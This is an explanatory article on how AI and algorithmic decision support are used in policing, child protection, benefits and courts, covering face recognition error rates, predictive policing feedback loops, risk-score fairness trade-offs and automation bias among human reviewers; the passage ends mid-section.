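# AI Decision Support in Policing and Public Agencies, and the Limits of Human Judgment

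## How agencies use AI to advise officials

AI decision support in government is software whose output informs an official who keeps the formal power to decide. The official may be a police officer, a judge, a child-protection caseworker or a clerk in a benefits office. The output may be anything from a risk score to a page of draft text. Much of this happens outside national government. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) expects AI to have its most immediate effects in American state and local offices, where staff issue marriage licenses and take applications for food assistance and unemployment benefits.

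An automated decision takes effect without an official deciding the individual case, as when a computer stops a benefit on the night a reporting deadline passes. If the computer instead puts the case in a clerk's queue with the note "recommend stopping payment", that is decision support, and nothing happens to the claimant until the clerk acts. Agencies say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must approve or act on each output before it takes effect.

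### When advice works like a decision

A man who has lost his job might apply for help through a clerk, who types his answers into a form. Software then assigns him a category that determines which kinds of help he can get. The clerk may change the category, but only with a written reason and a supervisor's signature. If forty people are waiting and the clerk confirms the category almost every time, what is formally decision support comes close to an automated decision, because the man's outcome depends on his answers and the scoring rules much as it would without a clerk.

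A low rate of departures from the software's advice doesn't show whether officials review that advice. A clerk who reads every file and finds the software right would have the same rate as a clerk who reads none and follows the software. Telling them apart requires knowing what each clerk looked at and whether she could have chosen otherwise.

Polish job centers used a similar system between 2014 and 2019. Front-line staff held a computer-based interview with each unemployed person, and the software scored every entry from 0 to 8 and computed a profile from the total, according to GISWatch, a civil-society report on technology and rights. The profile determined what assistance the person could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's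 category afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centers called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. GISWatch classifies the system as automated decision-making even though staff conducted every interview.

Governments differ on when a system that advises officials counts as automated decision-making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines full automation as a system making a decision about a client on its own. Partial automation covers any lesser contribution, including a score or summary that an officer sees before the officer makes the decision, and it carries duties such as an impact assessment and a route for recourse. The guide excludes only mechanical steps, such as applying an age limit of 18 that the regulation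 itself sets.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies a narrower test to American federal hiring. Kupor, who heads the US Office of Personnel Management, asks agencies whether the AI output was a "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that it in fact supplied the justification. The output generally does not count as a principal basis if the official works through the underlying record and reaches her own conclusion. If she ratifies the output without independent review, it counts even though she signed the decision. A tool that summarizes applications therefore comes under the Canadian rules as soon as an officer sees the summary, while under the American test it matters whether she also reviews the applications and reaches her own conclusion. The American test is closer to what matters for the applicant, but it is much harder for an outsider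 to check.

### What the official receives

The tools differ most plainly in what they put in front of the official.

- A place to patrol. Software forecasts where crime is likely, and commanders decide where to send officers. The example here is an older one: in 2018 the public learned that the New Orleans Police Department had been using software from the data company Palantir for this purpose, as Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, recount.
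- A score for a person. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives hotline staff a number from 1 to 20 when someone reports a concern about a child. The staff decide whether to open an investigation.
- A list of possible faces. Clearview AI compares a photograph with images collected from the web and returns the most similar ones. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is a customer, and its agents decide which of the people on the list, if any, to look into.
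- An alert. ShotSpotter, which the New York City Police Department uses, places microphones around a neighborhood and notifies police of sounds classified as gunfire. The decision is whether to send a patrol, and how officers approach the people they find there.
- A flagged claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions runs a machine-learning model over requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff decide whether a flagged request gets paid. Outsiders know little about it. The Public Law Project, a charity, complained to a parliamentary committee that the department rarely volunteers information on its use of machine learning against fraud, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*
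- A recommended outcome. New Jersey judges receive the Public Safety Assessment before they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. It turns nine facts about the person's age, charge and record into scores, and a court-approved matrix turns the scores into recommended conditions of release.
- A drafted text. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras, as Techdirt describes it. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida was using it in early 2025. The officer edits and submits the report, and prosecutors later rely on it when they decide on charges.

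Some of these systems are hardly AI in the current sense. The Public Safety Assessment is a points formula that can be calculated by hand. The Canadian guide therefore covers simple rules and regression as well as neural networks, provided that they assist or replace judgment. That scope seems right for the questions here, because a judge who relies on a score does so in the same way whatever produced it. Drafted text is different in kind because it gives the official wording and a selection of facts rather than a score to dispute.

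### Why officials have a choice to make

Discretion is the freedom that law and policy give an official to choose between outcomes in a single case. Legislatures can remove it from some decisions by writing precise rules, such as the age limit above, but they cannot do this for decisions about whether a home is safe for a child or whether a claimant had a good reason to quit a job.

The classic account of front-line officials' discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. It covers police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. They have more cases than time, and their instructions fit many of those cases badly, so they develop their own routines. Together, their choices become the policy that citizens experience. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*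 (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) takes from Lipsky and the economist Herbert Simon the point that no one can write instructions for every case, so someone on the spot must interpret vague laws and reconcile conflicting orders.

More capable software might reduce that problem by handling more of the variety. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, raise another concern that better software would not remove. Civil servants have different moral dispositions, which correct and complement one another across an agency and make it more likely that somebody questions a bad instruction. A single system advising every official could reduce those differences.

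But this variety can also be a disadvantage for the people affected by the decisions. Two families in the same situation can get opposite decisions because different caseworkers answered their calls. Under an older ideal of bureaucracy, which Schmitz and Bryson trace to the sociologist Max Weber, officials carry out the law predictably and keep their own convictions out of it. Discretion is therefore a reason both to keep officials and to advise them.

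### Four things to do with an output

Suppose a system flags a housing claim for possible undeclared income. The clerk handling the claim can accept the flag and refuse payment, reject it and pay in full, or modify the recommended outcome, perhaps by paying a reduced amount. She can also seek more evidence before deciding, by asking the claimant for payslips or calling the employer. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, so rejecting and modifying both count. Seeking more evidence is not itself an override, though it may lead to one.

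Accepting an AI recommendation may take one click, while seeking more evidence takes time a clerk needs for the next claimant. How easily an official can respond in other ways also depends on the tool. A drafted report is easy to modify because the text is already open in an editor, but a dispatcher who gets a gunshot alert has only minutes to act and little other information to check.

In practice, officials also ignore some of the advice they receive, a response the fourfold list omits. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm put too much weight on historical data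 and particular risk factors. A caseworker who ignores a middling score may still do what it suggested, so counting agreements between officials and software overstates the software's influence.

### Two kinds of error, and a line between them

A false positive is a person or event that the system flags wrongly, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraud or a firework reported as a gunshot. A false negative is one that the system should have flagged but didn't, such as a child in danger whose case got a low score. An official who sees a false positive might notice the mistake, but a false negative usually produces no alert, so officials won't find it even if they check every flag carefully.

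Many tools compute a score and raise a flag only when it is at or above a threshold. For example, a county might use a 20-point scale and investigate every family scoring 15 or more. Some children in families scoring 14 will come to harm. If the county lowers the threshold to 10, it reaches more of those children but also investigates more homes where nothing is wrong. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so reducing both requires a better tool or better information. How many flags are false also depends on how rare the problem is that the tool is meant to detect.

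Setting the threshold requires a judgment about how much weight to give harm to different people, and someone has usually made that judgment before the official opens the file. Agencies may not be well placed to make it. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, which *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports in full. One employee, a privacy specialist, described asking vendors for performance figures and then not knowing whether the answers were good. She wanted someone with technical knowledge to say what error rates and thresholds were acceptable.

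### Why agencies adopt the tools

Agencies are short of staff, and the amount of material staff must review keeps growing. A single incident can leave hours of body-camera video, phone records and interviews to transcribe. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that the uses of AI that drew the most interest at an April 2026 meeting of police leaders included faster report writing, crime analysis and help with staffing. At one agency, a deputy built a tool over two weekends to transcribe investigative interviews, and investigators now use it.

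The institute also reports that 83 percent of the agencies present had formally deployed at least one AI tool, while 44 percent had trained nobody in AI. These figures deserve some caution because the meeting was by invitation, Microsoft hosted and helped fund it, and the 13 agencies came mostly from the West Coast. Neither percentage is possible as a share of 13, so they may count individual participants. The figures are adequate evidence that some departments deploy AI before training staff, but they can't be used as estimates for the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that each of these agencies must make its own decision about AI without the expertise to assess the products.

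The other motive is to improve decisions. If caseworkers with the same facts reach different answers, some children stay in danger and some families face needless investigations. A consistent second opinion might help, and a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025) supports this. Child-protection workers had access to an algorithmic tool for some children and not for others. Injury-related hospitalizations were 6 percentage points lower in the group with the tool, a 29 percent reduction, with the rate of investigation held constant. Workers seem to have directed the same amount of investigation toward the children who needed it more. The result supports giving workers advice but not replacing them, since they still made the decisions.

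Often nobody at an agency weighs a tool and chooses it, though all these reasons assume that someone does. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* reports that most AI reached the cities outside a competitive purchase, through free subscriptions, donations, small sums on a government purchasing card, or contracts borrowed from another government. Palantir gave New Orleans its software for free, so the city's usual checks never started, and key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement.

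Vendors also add AI features to products that an agency already owns. City employees described suppliers who refused to let them opt out, and features built so deeply into essential software that staff struggled to turn them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable, but it would be harder for a city to drop the system that holds its case files. Similarly, Kupor writes that his office will keep adding AI features to the hiring tools that federal agencies use. In policing, a critic of Motorola's body cameras told The Riverside Record that the company could add face recognition through a later update. Motorola had not done so, but the concern is that little would prevent it.

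When a feature arrives like this, the agency misses the point at which it would normally ask how often the tool errs, where to set its threshold and what an official should do when they doubt it. Any checking is then left to the official using the tool.

Explaining his department's plans for AI-drafted reports, a police official named Meier told The Riverside Record that officers would have to review each one "because their name is on it". His explanation reflects the two claims on which decision support rests, that the official will catch the system's errors and that the official's presence keeps someone answerable for the outcome. An officer can still be answerable when she fails to catch an error, since she can sign a report containing a mistake she had no real chance of seeing.

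## What a score, match or flag tells an official

An official can catch a system's errors only if she knows what its output means. With many of the tools public agencies use, people commonly misread the number beside a name as the chance that the system is right about that person. How far off they are depends on facts that don't appear on the screen.

### Inside a face search

Suppose a detective has a still of a thief from a shop's camera, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. The police already hold templates of their reference images, such as custody photographs. The software gives each of these a score for its similarity to the probe's template and ranks the results. According to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025), what the detective sees depends on two settings, the number of top matches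 the search returns and the threshold, which is the similarity score a reference image must reach to be listed.

A slide by Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists eight ranked candidates. The top two score 3.142 and 2.998, and the last scores 0.016. Without a threshold, a reviewer looks at all eight, but with a threshold of 3.0 she looks only at the first. Some systems put their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, which makes them easier to mistake for probabilities than a score like 3.142. The "93 percent" match that preceded Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida was a similarity score. It measures how alike two templates are on one vendor's scale and does not show how many other people would have scored as high.

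A search can also return candidates when the person sought is not in the database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls searches with the threshold set to zero "investigation". In these searches the algorithm always returns a fixed number of candidates, as Neurotechnology's vendor page *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains, and the reviewer must reject them all if the person sought is absent. The detective doesn't know beforehand whether the thief is in the database. If he has never been in custody, his photograph is not there, and every candidate on her list is the wrong person. Comparing the two faces herself gives her limited protection, because the software picked the top candidate, perhaps out of millions, for looking like the thief.

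A match is a reason to look into someone. The police inspectorate found that some British investigators did not realize a match counts as intelligence and not as admissible evidence, according to *Police Facial Recognition Oversight Failings Raise Public Confidence Risks*, a page on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

### The chance that an alert is right

In live face recognition, cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist and alert officers when a score reaches the threshold. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted, and the system detects 90 percent of wanted people and raises 1 false alert for every 1,000 others. It would give 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones from the other 49,990 people, so about 15 percent of its alerts would be right.

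The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that a flagged person is wanted equals the true alerts as a share of all alerts, true and false. Writing W for "wanted" and A for "alert":

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / [P(A | W) × P(W) + P(A | not W) × P(not W)]

Here P(W) is the base rate, 10 in 50,000 or 0.0002. The rule gives 0.9 × 0.0002 divided by (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.9998), which is 0.15.

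A salesman could truthfully say that this system clears 99.9 percent of innocent people, and an officer who heard that might think each alert almost certain. She would be confusing the chance that an innocent person triggers an alert with the chance that someone who triggers an alert is innocent. The second chance depends on the base rate, which is the share of people scanned who are wanted. If 500 of the 50,000 people were wanted instead of 10, 90 percent of the alerts from the same cameras at the same settings would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a benefits office that screens thousands of claims for a rare fraud.

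### What London's cameras found

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publishes figures for each deployment of live face recognition. The rows in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) cover 6 January to 16 October and add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts. The force confirmed 17 of those alerts as false, so by its count more than 99 percent were right. It lists roughly 50 others as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, the share would still be near 98 percent.

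This is so far from 15 percent mainly because false alerts were much rarer than in the example, at about one in 270,000 faces instead of one in 1,000. At that rate, the 9 true alerts in the example would come with an average of 0.2 false ones. People on the watchlist were also somewhat more common, with one true alert for about every 1,600 faces.

Good photographs and a strict threshold both help reduce false alerts. The watchlist consists mainly of custody images, and police exclude security camera stills as too inaccurate, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The worked example therefore fairly represents the technology as London first used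 it.

The record can't include the wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who they were. Measuring how often the cameras miss people requires a test with known faces. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found that the force's software detected 89 percent of the people on a watchlist, with at worst 1 false alert per 6,000 passers-by when the list held 10,000 images. At that rate, London's 4.65 million faces would have produced about 775 false alerts, rather than the 17 recorded. A stricter threshold on the street probably explains much of the gap, though it would also lead to more misses. Some of the gap may come from the counting, because the force itself decides which alerts were false.

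British Transport Police got a very different result at London stations, where they scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. That is a lower rate of false matches than on London's streets, but it did not make the cameras more useful, because hardly anyone the police were looking for seems to have walked past.

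An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. An officer about to stop someone needs the share of alerts that are false, which in the 2026 record is about 0.6 percent. That is still low, but more than a thousand times the rate per face.

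A correct alert does not by itself justify an arrest. The 2026 rows contain about 1,500 arrests, so nearly half of the alerts led to none. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do. The Straits Times reporter watched officers question one such man briefly and let him go.

Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about once in 18 times if the share were half, but only about once in 600 times if it were 30 percent. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer without a racial breakdown of the faces scanned.

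### When records stand in for crimes

An officer can usually check a face match by establishing who the person is. Crime forecasts and risk scores are harder to check, because the outcome they predict is often a record of what officials did. Police data contain arrests and reported incidents, so they omit unreported burglaries and include arrests of people who did nothing. The Allegheny screening tool has a similar problem, because its designers trained it to predict whether a court will remove a child from home, not whether someone will hurt the child.

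Police records are often not a fair sample of crime. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, cites the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, who point out that if police concentrate on certain neighborhoods and ethnic groups, their records will over-represent those neighborhoods and groups. The output of software trained on those records then reflects where police have looked as well as where crime happens.

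Forecasts based on police records can make a distortion in those records permanent. For example, two neighborhoods may have the same amount of crime, while past records show 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Suppose a patrol records one incident for each day it spends in either place. If the department divides the next 100 patrol days in proportion to the records, the totals become 120 and 80, and the first neighborhood's share of recorded crime stays at 60 percent for as long as the department uses this rule. If the department instead sends every patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, the totals become 160 and 40, and the first neighborhood's share rises to 80 percent.

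Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a general version of this. Their model is an urn containing one ball for each recorded incident, with one color for neighborhood A and another for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and police go to the neighborhood of that color. If they discover a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. When crime is even slightly more common in A, the urn eventually fills almost entirely with A's color, and nearly all patrols go to A. They propose changing the data going in, so that a crime discovered where police go constantly counts for less than one discovered where they seldom go. With that correction, the system can learn the true crime rates.

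Lum and Isaac simulated the effect with real data in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading seller of crime forecasts, on drug offenses recorded by police in Oakland, California. Survey estimates put drug use at similar levels across the city's racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. To imitate what extra patrols would find, they added 20 percent more recorded crime in the places the algorithm chose, and its forecasts then focused even more on those places. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same mechanism, in which new arrests become more training data.

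PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime and relied on offenses that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, which don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that adding reported incidents to their model reduces the runaway effect but doesn't remove it as long as the data also include crimes that officers discover. A system that used only victims' reports would avoid this loop, but victims don't report equally everywhere. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated a forecasting system for Bogotá in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (2021), and the predicted hot spots shifted away from districts where victims are less likely to go to the police.

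### What happened when police tried prediction

None of this shows whether forecasts reduced crime. Police departments in the United States tried several kinds of forecasts in the 2010s, and the programs below have since ended.

The best result comes from a Los Angeles trial that George Mohler and colleagues, some of them founders of PredPol, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). Each day, the trial randomly assigned officers in three police divisions a map of small areas chosen by either the algorithm or a crime analyst. Across Los Angeles and a parallel trial in Kent, England, the algorithm's areas contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. In Los Angeles, patrols using the algorithm's map were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4 percent, while patrols using the analysts' map had no significant effect. The random assignment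 makes this good evidence, though the founders had a commercial interest in the result. In a 2018 follow-up, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. This is evidence against the algorithm making arrests more skewed than the analysts did, but it doesn't show whether the analysts' own choices were fair. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing budget pressure from the pandemic. A year earlier, its inspector general had been unable to determine whether the software reduced crime.

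In 2012, the research institute RAND ran a 29-week trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three police districts acted on monthly forecasts of property crime, and three similar districts carried on as before. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood, 2014) reports no statistically significant difference in property crime. The trial therefore gave the department no evidence for keeping the program. However, with six districts it could have missed a modest effect, and commanders did not apply the program consistently.

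Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked residents by their risk of being involved in a shooting, and the 2013 pilot named 426 of them. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), a RAND study, compared these people with similar residents who were not on the list. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The study suggests that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting, although the program was meant to prevent shootings. Three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on the list. Later versions scored several hundred thousand people. The police department stopped using the program in November 2019.

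In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organization, checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime, a place and a police shift. Fewer than 100 coincided with a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent.

Patrols probably didn't deter the predicted crimes, since a Plainfield captain told The Markup that officers hardly used the predictions. A better explanation for the few matches is that crime is very rare in any one small area on any one shift, so even a forecast that finds places with ten times the normal risk will nearly always be followed by no crime. The audit therefore doesn't prove that the predictions were worse than guessing, because showing that would require knowing the crime rate in the areas left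 out. It does show that a single prediction was of little use to the officer who received it, since more than 99 times in 100 no reported crime matched it. Plainfield stopped using the software. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business.

### Why one score can be fair and unfair at once

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants by their risk of committing another offense. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with any new charges against them over the next two years. Among defendants who were not charged with a new offense, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The tool also mistakenly gave low scores to 48 percent of white defendants who did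 reoffend, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants who did.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the scores meant the same for Black and white defendants. Among those the tool rated above low risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

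Both sides had their numbers right. The table gives an invented case with a score that has only two levels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| High scores | 750 | 250 |
| Rearrested among high scores | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low scores | 250 | 750 |
| Rearrested among low scores | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| High scores among people not rearrested | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
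| Low scores among people rearrested | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since a high score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest in both groups and a low score means 20 percent. Yet among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high score. This happens because group A has a higher base rate of rearrest. A calibrated tool therefore has to give high scores to a larger share of group A, and 40 percent of the high scorers in each group are false positives.

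Chouldechova put this into a formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate, V the share of high scorers who reoffend, and D the share of reoffenders who score high. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × D

If two groups have the same V and D but different p, their false positive rates must differ. Similarly, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibration and equal error rates can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

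An agency can equalize false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but then "high risk" means something different depending on the defendant's race, and in the United States this would face a constitutional challenge. Better software would shrink the differences but not remove them, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Judges have reason to want "high risk" to mean the same for every defendant, while defendants who would never have reoffended have reason to care how often people like them get that label. In its 2016 Loomis ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, with written warnings.

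The base rates in the dispute come from police records. In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants faced a new charge within two years and so counted as reoffenders. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of that difference comes from policing. A score could then predict rearrest equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

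## Why officials defer to automated advice

An official may understand exactly what a score means and still accept a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on bad advice. For example, a clerk stops a benefit because software flagged undeclared income, although payslips in the same file show the claimant declared it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a hotline worker sees a low risk score and overlooks a doctor's note about bruises.

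An official can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of cases and a clerk working alone is right in 80 percent. She halves her errors by following the tool every time, and when nothing in the file reveals that it is wrong, she has good reason to rely on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, adopts the standard from research on human operators that trust in an aid should match its reliability. To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter therefore has to show that people could have known better, for instance by giving the same cases to a second group without the advice.

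People also make the opposite mistake. In algorithm aversion, they reject automated advice in favor of their own judgment, even when the advice is more reliable. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

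Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or another belief one already holds. An official who distrusts a certain group may accept a high risk score for one of its members but override the same score for someone from another group. Her overall rate of agreement with the software would not reveal this.

### Four premises behind the human reviewer

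Many governments let agencies use an algorithm only with a human reviewer, on the assumption that people can catch its errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes this assumption.

1. The official has information that the system lacked or misread.
2. She looks at it.
3. She recognizes that it conflicts with the system's output.
4. She is willing to act on the conflict.

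An error gets through if any of these fails, so the chance of catching one is a product:

P(caught) = P(has information) × P(looks, if she has it) × P(recognizes the conflict, if she looks) × P(acts, if she recognizes it)

If each factor is 0.9, the official catches 66 percent of the errors. If she looks only 30 percent of the time and the other factors stay at 0.9, she catches 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a conscientious official with good information can still be a weak safeguard.

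### Having information and looking at it

In a face search, the reviewer may have little to go on except the photographs that the software has already compared. David White and colleagues tested people in this position in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants checked lists of candidates that a passport office's system had selected as similar to an applicant, and they made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. These results suggest that asking an official to look at both photographs is a weak check unless she has unusual skill or another source of information. They don't demonstrate automation bias, since nobody was ignoring clear evidence.

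*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students carried out a simulated flight task while watching a set of gauges that were always right and gave them all the information they needed. Some also had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended responses, and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

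A second experiment recorded whether people checked automated advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could open the underlying data to check each diagnosis, and the researchers logged what they opened. Most checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

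Checking less can be a sensible use of time. If a tool errs once in 200 cases and a check takes five minutes, a clerk will spend nearly 17 hours to find one error. The more accurate the tool, the longer she spends per error found, but the harm to the person wrongly flagged stays the same. Laboratory results fit this account. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. By the police's own count, more than 99 percent of alerts from London's face recognition cameras are correct, so an officer is likely to miss the rare errors.

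### Recognizing the conflict

The system's answer can also change how people see the evidence. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. Labels from both sources shifted ratings equally toward the stated answer, even though the volunteers trusted human identification less. An officer who compares two photographs already knowing that the software matched them is in a similar position.

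Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how well people judge risk scores in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Online participants used a risk assessment to help predict whether defendants would break the conditions of pretrial release or whether borrowers would default on loans. Changing how the assessment was shown sometimes improved the predictions. But under every arrangement, participants could not judge the accuracy of the assessment or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the assessment more when it performed better.

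In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied how 292 people used recommendations in an online prediction task. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66 percent of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its answer. However, they intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations. Officials could likewise accept a tool because they can override it, and then override it in the wrong cases.

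People who rely on software may also lose the skill of recognizing errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a system handles more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they need to take over. The best evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared bowel examinations that doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients. In a benefits office, new clerks may never learn to assess claims unaided if software assesses every claim for them.

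### Being willing to act

Officials may notice an error in automated advice and still leave it uncorrected because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. A rule that makes clerks justify every override in writing also adds effort, but only for clerks who disagree with the software.

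People may also defer because it shifts responsibility away from them. *Computer Says No* (2021) connects automation bias to mental shortcuts that make it easier to assign responsibility for an outcome to the system. People who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found fewer errors of both omission and commission when participants knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance.

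Accountability may not work this way inside an agency. The students in the experiment had to answer for getting the task right. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face public blame if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody may ever learn that a defendant she detained would have been harmless. If an agency blames officials mainly for errors that follow an override, accountability gives them a reason to agree with the software. Its effect depends on whether officials have to explain their decisions to follow the software as well as their decisions to override it.

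### Advice that changes priorities

Even an official who satisfied all four premises could decide differently because of the software. Green and Chen showed how in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). The participants decided whether to release defendants before trial or approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than a prediction, since detention deprives a defendant of liberty and refusing a loan leaves a family without help.

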